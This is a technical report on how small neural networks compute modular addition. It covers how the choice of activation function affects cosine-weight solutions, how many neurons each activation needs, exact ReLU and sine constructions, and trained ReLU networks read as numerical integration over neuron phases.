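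In this network both inputs use the same weights, so each neuron has a single input phase φ and an output phase close to 2φ. The argument about odd functions still applies because adding 180° to φ flips the sign of the pre-activation but shifts the output phase by 360°, which leaves it unchanged. Odd contributions from opposite phases therefore cancel.

The swap is good evidence that the trained solution depends on the even part of the activation. It is weaker evidence about the formula, because perfect accuracy only requires the right answer to score highest. The network also had an average of about 46 neurons for each of the 11 frequencies, which leaves a lot of room for unwanted waves to cancel. The loss rises at z⁸, perhaps because fewer neurons effectively take part in the cancelling. With that activation, a neuron whose pre-activation is half the largest contributes only 1/256 as much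 before the output weights.

### Training with odd, even and mixed activations

Networks trained from scratch divide in much the same way. Wang and colleagues trained networks with p = 113 and 2,000 neurons on 80% of the pairs. Those using the square or ReLU did well on the held-out pairs, while those using tanh or the linear function did not.

Wang and colleagues base their explanation on the activation's second derivative at zero, which drives the growth of cosine weights when training starts from small values. For smooth activations, this agrees with the phase average. When the weights are small, C is approximately A²/4 times the second derivative at zero, so an activation without a z² term has almost no useful output at that scale. ReLU has a corner at zero and no second derivative there, so they treat it separately, using the average calculated above. The activation's even part accounts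 for both ReLU and smooth activations.

The absolute value of z³ helps to test whether the z² term alone or the even part as a whole matters, because its second derivative at zero is 0 but it is an even function with a constant of 0.865. Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, trained two-layer networks with it and found that accuracy on held-back pairs rose to its maximum and stayed there. With plain z³, accuracy rose and then fell. A network using z² for positive inputs and −z² for negative ones, which makes the function odd, did not grok. These results favour the explanation based on the whole even part.

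Salah and Yevick also mixed the two kinds of function, using z + az² with a from 0.1 to 5. With p = 27 and 80% of the pairs used for training, the network grokked sooner as a increased. They attribute the delay at small a to the linear term. On average, though, the linear term contributes nothing, and a larger a also strengthens the useful term, since C = a/2. The experiment changes both the strength of the useful term and the linear term's share, so it doesn't show which one determines when the network groks.

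Their conclusion that fast grokking requires an even activation is too strong. ReLU and GELU both contain the odd term z/2, and networks learn modular arithmetic with either. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trained four-layer networks on multiplication modulo 97, with five runs per activation. Every GELU and ReLU run succeeded, after an average of 24,400 steps with GELU and 93,200 with ReLU. GELU was faster by a similar factor on addition. Since the two functions have identical odd parts, the odd part cannot explain the difference in speed. The study attributes the difference to how the overall size of the weights decays during training.

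He et al. report that a pure square activation often makes training unstable, because a few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned grow much faster than the others and dominate the output. ReLU consistently produced the expected cosine weights.

### Odd activations with other weights

Odd activations contribute zero on average in a network with one hidden layer and plain cosine weights, but not necessarily in other networks. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, three of the five four-layer tanh networks learned multiplication within 400,000 steps.

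A network with a single hidden layer can still get a nonzero C from an odd activation such as z³. Because the inputs are one-hot, adding a constant to all of a neuron's input weights shifts every pre-activation by the same amount, h. With z³, the neuron then computes (z + h)³ = z³ + 3hz² + 3h²z + h³. The term 3hz² is even, so the shifted neuron has C = 3h/2, by this report's calculation. A linear activation gains nothing from such a shift. The ReLU networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* hardly use one. Across 15 runs, the shift averaged 0.009, compared with a typical weight height of 0.45. But ReLU doesn't need a shift, so these runs don't show how often a tanh network would learn one.

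The sine is the clearest exception. It is odd, so it gives C = 0 with cosine weights, yet *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* proves that two sine neurons are enough to add any fixed number of terms exactly. For two terms, one solution (again worked out for this report) uses input weights that rise in a straight line with the input, and the activation supplies the wave that the weights supply in the other networks. The first neuron has input weights wa and wb, so its output is sin(w(a+b)). The second has 45° added to each input weight, so its output is sin(w(a+b) + 90°) = cos(w(a+b)). With output weights sin wc and cos wc, the two neurons add up to exactly cos(w(a+b−c)).

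## How many neurons each activation needs

The phase average describes a network with infinitely many neurons. With finitely many, waves that average to zero over all phases may not cancel completely. The number of neurons needed depends on the activation, but even more on the choice of phases. With random phases, ReLU needs about three times as many neurons as the square, and GELU can need over a hundred times as many. With well-chosen phases, three squaring neurons or five ReLU neurons can add modulo 113. The calculations in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.

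Phases that work with one activation can fail with another. The twelve neurons described above for p = 5, with six phase pairs per frequency, give exact logits with the square activation. With ReLU and the same weights, the network outputs 4 for 1 + 0, because the logit of 4 is 2.46 and the logit of the correct answer, 1, is 0.97.

### A square has few harmonics and ReLU has infinitely many

The reason is easiest to see when both inputs have the same phase φ and the output phase is 2φ. The pre-activation is then a single cosine wave:

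cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos θ, where θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ.

Applying an activation to this wave produces harmonics, which are cosines of whole-number multiples of θ. For the square and for the absolute value, which is the part of ReLU that survives averaging, they are

- cos²θ = ½ + ½ cos 2θ
- |cos θ| = (4/π) · (½ + ⅓ cos 2θ − (1/15) cos 4θ + (1/35) cos 6θ − …)

The useful harmonic is cos 2θ, because 2θ = w(a+b) + 2φ contains the sum of the inputs. The square produces no higher harmonics. The absolute value has a corner at zero and produces infinitely many. The strength of cos 2nθ is proportional to 1/(4n² − 1), so relative to the useful harmonic, cos 4θ has a strength of 0.2, cos 6θ of 0.086 and cos 8θ of 0.048.

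Suppose m neurons have evenly spaced phases φ = 0, 360°/m, 2 · 360°/m and so on. Multiplying harmonic number q by the output weight gives two waves, with phases (q + 2)φ and (q − 2)φ. Summing over the neurons cancels each wave unless its multiplier of φ is a multiple of m, including 0. For q = 2, the multiplier q − 2 is 0, so the useful wave remains for every m.

An unwanted wave cancels unless its multiplier is divisible by the number of neurons, m. With the square activation, the unwanted waves have multipliers of 2 and 4 (ignoring signs), so they cancel with three neurons or with five or more. With ReLU, some higher harmonic always has a multiplier divisible by m, so part of that harmonic survives at every width.

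ReLU also has a linear part, z/2, which is the first harmonic. This part has multipliers 3 and 1, so it cancels for every m except 1 and 3. Three evenly spaced neurons are therefore enough for the square activation but not for ReLU.

### Evenly spaced phases leave an error of order 1/m²

For an even number of ReLU neurons, from six upwards, the strongest surviving harmonic is number m − 2. Relative to the useful wave, its size is

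3/((m − 3)(m − 1)),

which is about 0.09 for m = 8 and 0.015 for m = 16. In a wide network, doubling the number of neurons divides this error by about four.

An odd number of neurons works better. When m is even, the neurons form pairs with phases 180° apart, and each pair of ReLUs computes one absolute value. An odd m has no such pairs, so the neurons sample the absolute value at twice as many distinct points. For odd m ≥ 5, the strongest leftover is 3/((2m − 3)(2m − 1)). With five neurons it is 0.048, which is smaller than with eight.

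GELU has no corner, so its harmonics weaken much faster. The table gives the size of the largest leftover wave relative to the useful one. The GELU values are for input cosines of height 1 and a = b, where the pre-activations are largest.

| Neurons m | Square | ReLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.0020 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.000016 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.086 | 0.018 |
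| 16 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0000011 |

With 16 evenly spaced phases, GELU is exact for most practical purposes, while ReLU is still off by over 1%.

The eight ReLU neurons in the worked example of Zhong and colleagues correspond to the m = 8 row of this table. The logits these neurons produce for 3 + 4 differ from the pizza formula by up to 0.18, but part of that is overall scale, which doesn't affect the ranking of the answers. After rescaling, the largest difference is 0.07, or about 9% of the correct answer's logit.

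### Five ReLU neurons can add modulo 113

The answer can still be right when there are leftover waves. All the neurons here have the same frequency, so for a given a and b, every leftover is a wave in c with that frequency. Adding the leftovers to the useful wave gives another cosine with a slightly different height and peak position. Neighbouring candidates are 360°/p apart on this wave, so the right answer has the highest logit as long as the peak shifts by less than half that distance, 180°/p.

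The shift is smaller than the leftover waves because they come in pairs of similar strength that push the peak in opposite directions. With m neurons, the shift falls roughly as 1/m³. Five evenly spaced ReLU neurons keep it to at most 1.52°. The limit for p = 113 is a shift of 1.59°, so these five neurons give the right answer on all 12,769 pairs, and the same phases work for every smaller odd prime. Seven neurons are enough for every odd prime up to 337. The number needed grows only as the cube root of p.

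The five-neuron ReLU network classifies every pair correctly, but at p = 113 the right answer's lead over the best wrong one is only about one millionth on the worst pairs. Although this isn't a practical design, it shows that ReLU's higher harmonics don't prevent a tiny network from giving correct answers.

### With p phases, ReLU is exact

ReLU can also match a formula exactly. If p is odd and at least 5, p evenly spaced phases give the pizza formula times a constant. For p = 5, a = 3, b = 4 and k = 1, the five neurons contribute these amounts to the logit of the right answer, c = 2:

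| Phase φ | Pre-activation | After ReLU | Output weight at c = 2 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.500 | 0 | −0.809 | 0 |
| 72° | 1.309 | 1.309 | 0.309 | 0.405 |
| 144° | 1.309 | 1.309 | 0.309 | 0.405 |
| 216° | −0.500 | 0 | −0.809 | 0 |
| 288° | −1.618 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |

The total is 0.809. The same calculation for c = 0, 1, 3 and 4 gives −0.655, 0.250, 0.250 and −0.655. These values match the pizza formula exactly.

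It works because changing the inputs only rearranges the neurons. When p is odd, every number can be halved modulo p, so there are whole numbers h and d with a = h + d and b = h − d modulo p. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, they are h = 1 and d = 2. The pre-activation is then

2 cos(wd) · cos(wh + φ).

The angle wh is a multiple of 360°/p, which is also the spacing between the phases. Adding it to every phase gives the same set of phases in a different order. For example, 4 + 0 has h = 2 and d = 2, so its five pre-activations are the same as those for 3 + 4, but they belong to different neurons. The output phases make up for the change of order, and the logits are always

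(a factor that depends only on a − b) · cos(w(a+b−c)).

With p phases, the higher harmonics of ReLU that do not cancel line up with the useful wave and change only its height. They scale the wave by |cos(w(a−b)/2)| times a constant that is exactly 1 for p = 5 and about 24 for p = 113. The method fails for p = 3 because the linear part of ReLU does not cancel and reverses the sign of the wave for some pairs (a, b).

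The rearrangement doesn't depend on the activation, so GELU is exact in the same sense, with a different positive factor. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the factor is 0.896, and the five logits are −0.725, 0.277, 0.896, 0.277 and −0.725.

To get the clock formula, the factor has to be the same for all inputs. One way to do this is to give the two inputs separate phases and use one neuron for each of the p² combinations. Every pair of inputs then just rearranges the full grid of phases, so ReLU gives an exact multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)). This takes 25 neurons for p = 5 and 12,769 for p = 113, compared with six for the square activation. The ReLU network would have as many neurons as there are input pairs, which is half as many as the lookup table of Morwani and colleagues.

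The claim that cosine weights are only approximate for ReLU therefore doesn't hold for every choice of phases. It holds for random phases, and in general for evenly spaced phases when their number is small and unrelated to p.

### Random phases need far more neurons

With random phases, the relative error falls only as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many neurons. With evenly spaced phases and ReLU, halving the error takes only about 1.4 times as many.

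For the square, the unwanted part is typically about 2/√m of the answer wave's peak. The same calculation for ReLU gives about 3.6/√m. A ReLU neuron's contribution to a logit is typically 0.5 in size, but its useful part averages only 0.135, the constant from the previous section. ReLU therefore needs about 3.3 times as many neurons as the square to reach the same relative error.

Gromov observed this ordering when he kept his random-phase weights, changed the activation and measured accuracy at different widths. ReLU needed more neurons than the square, and GELU reached 100% only "at very large width". He had no proof that the weights work for activations other than powers such as the square, but offered these results as evidence that they do.

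GELU's result is surprising because GELU is smoother than ReLU, and its average useful part is almost the same as ReLU's when the input cosines have height 1. At that height, we estimate that GELU needs slightly fewer random neurons than ReLU.

The likely explanation is that the pre-activations are small. Gromov's network divides the summed input by √(2p) before applying the activation. For p = 97, the modulus he uses elsewhere in the paper, this shrinks the input cosines to a height of 0.07. At that height, GELU is close to z/2 + 0.4z², and the useful z² part has shrunk much more than the linear part. With random phases, the linear part doesn't cancel completely, and what remains can be larger than the useful wave.

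ReLU avoids this problem because its even and odd parts shrink at the same rate. The square has no linear part at all. A rough estimate of the total number of random-phase neurons that would make an error on any of the 9,409 pairs unlikely, with all frequencies in equal use, is:

| Activation, p = 97 | Height of input cosines | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Square | any | about 200 |
| ReLU | any | about 700 |
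| GELU | 0.07 | about 30,000 |

The estimate treats the errors in the logits as normally distributed, so only its order of magnitude is reliable. The explanation also depends on whether the scaling is applied inside or outside the activation. The formula in Gromov's appendix on these tests has the scaling outside. If the code had followed that formula, GELU should have done about as well as ReLU. GELU instead needed a very large width, which suggests that the scaling was inside, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

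GELU's difficulty here comes from combining random phases with small weights. When m is at least 4, evenly spaced phases remove the linear part completely, and smaller pre-activations then help because they make the rest of GELU closer to a square. Training can also increase the weights or adjust the phases, so these widths are weak evidence of how many neurons a trained GELU network needs.

### A proven width for random ReLU phases

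Wang and colleagues supply a proof for ReLU. They take N neurons with independent random phases and any nonzero frequencies, for an odd prime p. For any one input pair, they show that the probability of a right answer is at least

1 − 2p · exp(−NΔ²/72), where Δ = 4/(3π²) · (1 − cos(2π/p)).

Δ is the smallest gap between a neuron's average contribution to the right answer's logit and its average contribution to a wrong one. Each neuron contributes between −2 and 2 to a logit, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a logit divided by N is more than Δ/3 from its average is at most 2 · exp(−NΔ²/72). Summing this over the p candidates gives the bound. If every logit divided by N is within Δ/3 of its average, the right answer still leads by at least Δ/3.

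For p = 113, Δ is 0.00021, and the bound requires about 17 billion neurons for a 99% chance of being right on one pair. The number is so large because the theorem allows every neuron to have the same frequency, in which case the nearest wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. If the network uses all 56 frequencies equally, the average gap rises to 0.136. The same argument then requires about 39,000 neurons for a 99% chance of being right on one pair, or about 75,000 for the same chance of being right on all 12,769 pairs.

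Even these figures are far above what random phases need. The table compares the bound with an estimate based on the actual spread of the neurons' contributions, again for a 99% chance on one pair.

| p = 113, random phases | Proven to be enough | Estimated need |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 17 billion | about 120,000 |
| All frequencies equally | 39,000 | about 360 |

The bound is loose partly because it allows for contributions as large as 2, four times the typical size. With a single frequency, a bigger reason is that it treats the errors in different logits separately. Neighbouring candidates have nearly the same output weights, so their logits have nearly the same error, and most of it cancels in the difference between them.

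The theorem isn't a guide to the width that training requires. In the 2,000-neuron networks that Wang and colleagues trained at p = 113, the phases were learned rather than drawn at random.

### Exact solutions without cosine input weights

ReLU's difficulty with the clock formula comes from the cosine input weights. If the input weights increase linearly instead, the pre-activation can be the ordinary sum t = a + b, plus or minus a constant. This sum runs from 0 to 2p − 2, so the network only has to handle the wraparound at p.

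Three ReLUs can form a tent, a function that is 1 at a chosen whole number n and 0 at all others:

ReLU(t − n + 1) − 2 ReLU(t − n) + ReLU(t − n − 1).

The logit for candidate c is the sum of the tents at n = c and n = c + p, because both sums have remainder c. Neighbouring tents share neurons, so 2p − 1 neurons are enough for all of them, which is 9 for p = 5 and 225 for p = 113. The logit is exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other candidate. For example, 3 + 4 is 7, which has remainder 2 modulo 5. The tent at 7 gives 1 and the tent at 2 gives 6 − 10 + 4 = 0, so candidate 2 gets a logit of 1.

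If the logits don't have to be 1 and 0, four ReLU neurons are enough for any p. The remainder is

r = t − p · [ReLU(t − p + 1) − ReLU(t − p)],

since the bracket is 0 when t is below p and 1 otherwise. Give candidate c the logit 2cr − c², which equals r² − (r − c)². It is highest at c = r, and the right answer always leads by exactly 1. The four neurons are ReLU(t), ReLU(t − p + 1), ReLU(t − p) and ReLU(t + 1). The last is there because ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is always 1, which provides the constant that c² multiplies. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, r = 7 − 5 · (3 − 2) = 2, and the logits are 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0.

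The four-neuron solution needs large weights. For p = 113, its largest output weight is 2 · 112 · 113 = 25,312. The six squaring neurons with cosine weights, which compute the clock formula for a single frequency, can be scaled up to the same minimum lead of 1 with no weight larger than about 6. A penalty on large weights therefore works strongly against the four-neuron solution, which may be why trained networks don't resemble it.

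The two-neuron sine solution in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, described in the previous section, also uses straight-line input weights. The correct answer's score exceeds the next highest by 1 − cos(2π/p), which is at least 8/p².

The paper extends the comparison to sums of S numbers, using a network with the same input weights at every position. If each neuron can add a constant to its pre-activation, the same two sine neurons work for every S. For odd p, the paper also gives a network of (p − 1)/2 sine neurons without the constant that is right for every S, except when the sum is divisible by p. Then every sine is 0 and all the logits tie, so the overall accuracy is 1 − 1/p.

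For ReLU, the paper proves that adding S numbers modulo p requires at least (S − p)/(p + 2) neurons. The proof starts with S zeros and changes them to ones, one at a time. The correct answer cycles repeatedly through all p remainders, so the largest logit must keep changing to match. Each ReLU neuron adds at most one bend to the logits along this path, so the number of neurons limits how often the largest logit can change. For two numbers, the bound is zero or negative and therefore rules nothing out. For 1,000 numbers and p = 97, it requires at least 10 neurons.

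The four-neuron ReLU solution extends to longer sums with two more neurons for each further multiple of p that the sum can reach, for a total of at most 2S. The paper's own ReLU construction uses cosine weights, and its upper bound on width grows faster than exponentially with S.

For adding two numbers, the paper gives the smaller version mentioned earlier, which has 36p neurons, or 4,068 for p = 113. For each frequency, it uses eight ReLUs to approximate each of four squares, and four more neurons to subtract the waves in 2a and 2b that cause the false peaks in the three-phase squaring network.

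These constructions show what a network can represent, not necessarily what training finds. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* also reports training sine and ReLU networks on sums of two numbers modulo 307. With the same width and amount of data, the sine networks were more accurate, and their advantage grew as the networks became narrower, until training began to fail. Any ReLU network with at least four neurons could have represented the task, so the lower accuracy of those networks reflects the solutions that training reached.

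## Reading a trained ReLU network as a numerical integral

In the constructions so far, someone chose the phases or drew them at random. In a trained network, gradient descent sets them, and they could fall anywhere between those two cases. Yip and colleagues treated the sum over neurons as quadrature, which estimates an integral from a finite number of function values. Petrosyan, Dereventsov and Webster (2020) had already derived a general integral formula for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Neural network integral representations with the ReLU activation function*, but Yip and colleagues looked for the integral in trained weights.

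### Reducing a transformer to a sum over neurons

The main example is a one-layer transformer of the pizza type with p = 59, four attention heads and 512 hidden ReLU neurons. Its attention is constant and gives each of the two inputs a weight of ½. After 10,000 training passes over 80% of the 3,481 input pairs, the network answered every pair correctly.

With constant attention, every step before the ReLU is linear. The embedding, the attention matrices and the neurons' input weights therefore multiply together into one table, which holds a number u_i(a) for each neuron i and each input a. The steps after the ReLU are linear too, and they combine into one output weight W_ci for each neuron and candidate. This leaves

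logit of c ≈ Σ_i W_ci · ReLU(½u_i(a) + ½u_i(b)).

This is the two-layer network from the start of the report, with the same input weights for a and b. The formula is approximate because a transformer also has a path that bypasses the neurons. In most of the networks Yip and colleagues trained, that path accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the logits.

### Finding a frequency and a phase for each neuron

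Any list of 59 weights is the sum of a constant and 29 cosine waves, each with its own amplitude (height) and phase. Yip and colleagues rewrote every neuron's weights in this form and then took four steps.

1. They looked for each neuron's main frequency. For most neurons, one frequency explains over 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and over 98% of the variance in the output weights.
2. They grouped the neurons by main frequency. The input and output frequencies almost always agree, and the network uses four of them: 12, 18, 21 and 22.
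3. They compared phases. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, with an R² above 0.99 at frequency 12. This is the condition γ = α + β again, since the two inputs share one phase φ. It holds for a neuron's main frequency but not for its weaker ones.
4. They sorted each group by phase. At frequency 12, the gap between neighbouring phases averages 0.054 radians, or about 3°, with a standard deviation of 0.049. An average gap of that size means that the group has about 116 neurons.

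Readers can check the phase doubling by hand on a smaller network. Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, presented an early version of the work at a workshop, and their poster prints the weights of 44 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of two coordinates, x and y, plus a small constant, and has one printed output weight. The two input weights form an arrow with a length and an angle, which are the neuron's amplitude and phase. If the output phase is twice the input phase, the output weight should follow a cosine of twice that angle. For this report, we fitted the formula

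output weight = 1.07 · length · cos(2 · angle + 118°),

in which only the two constants, 1.07 and 118°, are free. These are the first six neurons on the poster:

| Weight on x | Weight on y | Length | Angle | Output weight from the formula | Printed output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.530 | −1.135 | 1.25 | −65° | 1.31 | 1.326 |
| −0.164 | −1.100 | 1.11 | −98° | 0.23 | 0.179 |
| 1.210 | −0.370 | 1.27 | −17° | 0.14 | 0.142 |
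| −0.478 | −1.072 | 1.17 | −114° | −0.43 | −0.458 |
| −1.017 | 0.799 | 1.29 | 142° | 1.03 | 1.101 |
| 0.342 | −0.048 | 0.35 | −8° | −0.08 | −0.083 |

The formula comes within 0.11 of the printed value for all 44 neurons, whose output weights range from −1.42 to 1.44.

### One rectangle per neuron

With these patterns, each neuron's contribution has a simple form. Define two angles:

- s = w(a+b)/2, half the angle that represents the sum of the inputs
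- t = wc, the angle that represents the candidate answer

The difference 2s − t is then w(a+b−c), the angle in the clock and pizza formulas. Averaging the two input waves gives cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(s + φ). The first factor is the same for every neuron of that frequency, so its size can come out of the ReLU and multiply the whole sum. What remains for neuron i is

(width of i) · ReLU(cos(s + φ_i)) · cos(t + 2φ_i),

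where the width is the neuron's input amplitude times its output amplitude, rescaled so that the widths in a group add up to 2π.

Yip and colleagues draw each neuron's contribution to the logit as a rectangle. Its width comes from the neuron's weights, and its height is the value of the function ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) at the neuron's phase. Side by side in order of phase, the rectangles follow the function's curve over the full circle, and their total area is the contribution of the whole group of neurons. The more closely the rectangles fit the curve, the closer their total area is to the integral.

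The integral itself has an exact value:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t), over a full circle.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Let θ = s + φ. The second angle, t + 2φ, becomes 2θ − (2s − t). Since the function repeats after a full circle, the starting point doesn't matter, and θ can run from −180° to 180°.
2. Split cos(2θ − (2s − t)) into cos 2θ · cos(2s − t) + sin 2θ · sin(2s − t). The sine term integrates to zero by the same symmetry as in the phase average. This leaves cos(2s − t) times the integral of ReLU(cos θ) · cos 2θ.
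3. The ReLU is zero unless θ lies between −90° and 90°. In that range the function is cos θ · cos 2θ = ½ cos θ + ½ cos 3θ. The first term integrates to 1 and the second to −⅓, which makes ⅔.

If cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the ReLU receives −cos(s + φ) instead. Adding 180° to φ undoes the change of sign and moves 2φ by a full turn, so the integral is again ⅔ cos(2s − t). Restoring the common factor gives ⅔ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the pizza formula times a constant. Zhong and colleagues had found by running every input that the neurons double the angle from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b), and the integral explains how.

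The last section's example, 3 + 4 modulo 5, is a small test case. Its five ReLU neurons contributed a total of 0.809 to the logit of the right answer. Treating each contribution as the height of a rectangle of width 2π/5, or 1.257, gives a total area of 0.809 · 1.257 = 1.017. The integral, with the same amplitudes, is 1.079, so the five rectangles fall 6% short. The shortfall is the same for every candidate here, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

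In the workshop paper, Yip and colleagues say that this reading overturns the idea of neurons as on-off switches that detect features. For this task, you can learn little from an individual neuron. About half of a group is switched off for any given input, and the answer depends on the total area, not on whether any particular neuron is on. But modular addition is a task about angles, which vary smoothly, and one such task can't show that neurons in other networks don't detect features.

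### Conditions for replacing the sum by an integral

Yip and colleagues call their general method the infinite-width lens, because the sum would become an integral if the layer had infinitely many neurons. They give three conditions for using it on a finite layer.

The first is that a single continuous variable orders the neurons, at least locally. In the pizza network, this variable is the phase φ, which is enough because both inputs pass through the same weights and so have the same phase.

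Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, tested how widely this holds. They collected the pre-activations of all neurons with the same frequency and counted the independent directions of variation. There should be two directions if the phases are equal and four if they are unrelated. In networks with constant or learned attention, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance. In networks with separate weights for the two inputs, there were four, each explaining about a quarter of the variance. The single variable therefore also works for networks of the kind that Nanda and colleagues studied, but not for networks with separate input weights. Those have two phases per neuron, so the sum approximates a double integral over a square, which a group of 128 neurons would cover only as densely as an 11-by-11 grid.

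The second condition is that the width of each neuron's rectangle is roughly proportional to the space around the neuron, measured as half the distance between its two neighbours. Neurons that are closer together should therefore have narrower rectangles.

The third is that the function changes little from one neuron to the next, for every input. ReLU has a corner but no jump, so this depends mainly on the size of the gaps. At the average gap of 0.054, the height changes by at most about 0.11 between neighbours, compared with a maximum height of 1.

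### The measured error is between that of even and random phases

Yip and colleagues measured the error by comparing the rectangle sum with the integral for every possible value of a + b. They report errors of 5%, 3%, 5% and 3% for frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. Each figure is the largest error over all values of a + b, divided by the average size of the integral.

These figures are only for the absolute value, the even part of ReLU, because the linear part integrates to zero and so has no size to divide by. They also appear to cover only one of the two components, a cosine and a sine, that the neurons supply for each frequency. The appendix lists errors for both, and dividing the sine errors by the same average gives 2% to 6%. For the whole ReLU, the listed errors are between 7% and 12% of the integral's average size, which is half that for the absolute value. These conversions are this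 report's own.

Comparison with even and random phases, whose quality is known, shows how good the fit is. The values for both are again the report's own and assume 128 neurons (the average for four frequencies) with equal widths.

| Phases | Largest error for the absolute value, relative to the integral's average size |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.06% |
| Trained network | 3–5% |
| Random | typically 35–40% |

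Using random phases, the case covered by the proof of Wang and colleagues, amounts to Monte Carlo integration, which estimates an integral from randomly chosen points. Random phases typically miss the peak value of the correct answer's logit by about 19%. The trained network's error is roughly ten times smaller at the same width, but still much larger than that of an even grid.

The small error is surprising given the gaps between phases. Yip and colleagues describe the phases at frequency 12 as roughly uniform, with a mean gap of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. The standard deviation of the gaps would be zero if the phases were evenly spaced and about as large as the mean if they were random. By this measure, the trained phases are hardly more regular than random ones, so even spacing cannot explain the small error.

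### Balanced phases matter more than even gaps

One possible explanation is that the second condition holds, with wide rectangles filling the wide gaps. Another is that the errors depend on only a few overall properties of the phases, and training gets those properties right. This report compares the two explanations using its own calculations on the 44 printed neurons.

As the previous section showed, each unwanted wave carries a multiple of φ and cancels if the neurons are balanced at that multiple. To measure the imbalance at 2φ, we place each neuron on a unit circle at twice its phase, weight it by its width, and find the centre of mass. The imbalance is the distance from the circle's centre to the centre of mass, which is 0 for perfect balance and 1 if all the neurons land on the same point. The same method works for 4φ, 6φ and 8φ. The last column of the table gives the size of each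 unwanted wave per unit of imbalance, relative to the useful wave.

| Multiple of the phase | Imbalance of the 44 trained neurons | Typical imbalance of random phases | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2φ | 0.006 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 4φ | 0.004 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 6φ | 0.021 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 8φ | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The neurons are almost perfectly balanced at 2φ and 4φ, where an imbalance would do the most damage. At 8φ, where it hardly matters, they are about as unbalanced as random phases. (We took each width to be the square of the arrow's length, since output amplitudes are close to proportional to input amplitudes.)

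The gaps between these 44 phases are uneven, with a mean of 8.2° and a standard deviation of 5.4°. The widths do not compensate for this, since their correlation with the space around each neuron is only 0.04. The second condition therefore fails for individual neurons, but the sum is still accurate. With s and t both 0, the rectangles for the absolute value add up to 96.5% of the exact integral. Random phases would typically give an error of about a third.

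This suggests that training reduces the errors that affect the logits most and leaves the rest of the arrangement random. The 44 neurons come from one frequency of one small network, so the pattern may not be general, but two other results agree with it.

He and colleagues found that in their ReLU network with p = 23, the averages of the cosine and sine of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ within a frequency group are all close to zero. Their proof for the square activation needs balance only at 2φ and 4φ, which they note is a much weaker condition than requiring uniform phases.

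The second result comes from *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, whose networks have separate input weights. With p = 97 and 256 ReLU neurons, a network whose weights were cosines with random phases got 97.9% of pairs right. With the frequencies and phases of a trained network, accuracy on held-out pairs was 99.96%. All the cosines had the same amplitude in both tests, so the improvement comes from the trained phases, possibly helped by the choice of frequencies, and not from differences in width.

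### How often the pattern appears across 151 networks

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks in all, which differed only in their random starting weights and training pairs. Most networks used three to five key frequencies, spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Input and output frequency agree for every neuron | 100 of 151 networks |
| They disagree for fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons | 27 more networks |
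| Phase doubling with R² above 0.9 at every key frequency | 78 of those 100 networks |
| Mean gap larger than its standard deviation | 54 of those 100 networks |
| All four measured errors below 0.1 | 295 of 358 frequency groups in those 100 networks |

The frequency check left out neurons whose largest component was a constant. The four errors in the last row are the cosine and sine errors for the absolute value and for the linear part. On the scale used there, 0.1 is about 12% of the average size of the absolute value's integral.

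Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained networks. The evidence for this is good, but they measured the error only in the 100 of the 151 networks that had passed the frequency check, and 18% of the frequency groups in those 100 had at least one error of 0.1 or more. We don't know how well the integral fits the other 51 networks, though it may fit about as well in the 27 that had only a few mismatched neurons.

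The gap check is weak evidence of uniform phases. By this report's estimate, a group of about 128 random phases passes it roughly 60% of the time, because their mean gap and its standard deviation are almost equal. The paper doesn't state whether a network had to pass at every key frequency. If so, only about one network in seven would pass with random phases, and 54 passing out of 100 would point to some real regularity.

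### Later work supports the phase pattern

Later papers have found the same relation between phases in other networks, including the ReLU network of He and colleagues described earlier. The neurons in that network also have nearly the same amplitude, so the rectangles have nearly equal widths.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* tested the relation with separate input weights, where the output phase should equal the sum of the two input phases. It first excluded neurons without a clear frequency, whose removal from the network changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. For the remaining neurons, pooled over 15 runs, the correlation between the output phase and the sum was 0.9986. These networks have square-wave input weights, so the phase relation doesn't depend on the exact shape of the wave. But the wave's shape does affect the height of each rectangle, so the integral derived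 above would need a different function.

In the same study, the phase relation also held in networks trained with 30% of the labels corrupted. The correlation was still at least 0.996 among neurons with a clear frequency, but the networks got only 0.40% of held-out pairs right. Replacing their input weights with pure square waves and their output weights with cosines, at the frequencies and phases found in the networks, raised accuracy to 95.8%. The phase relation alone therefore does not prove that a network adds correctly, since these networks had the right phases but the rest of their weights obscured the result.

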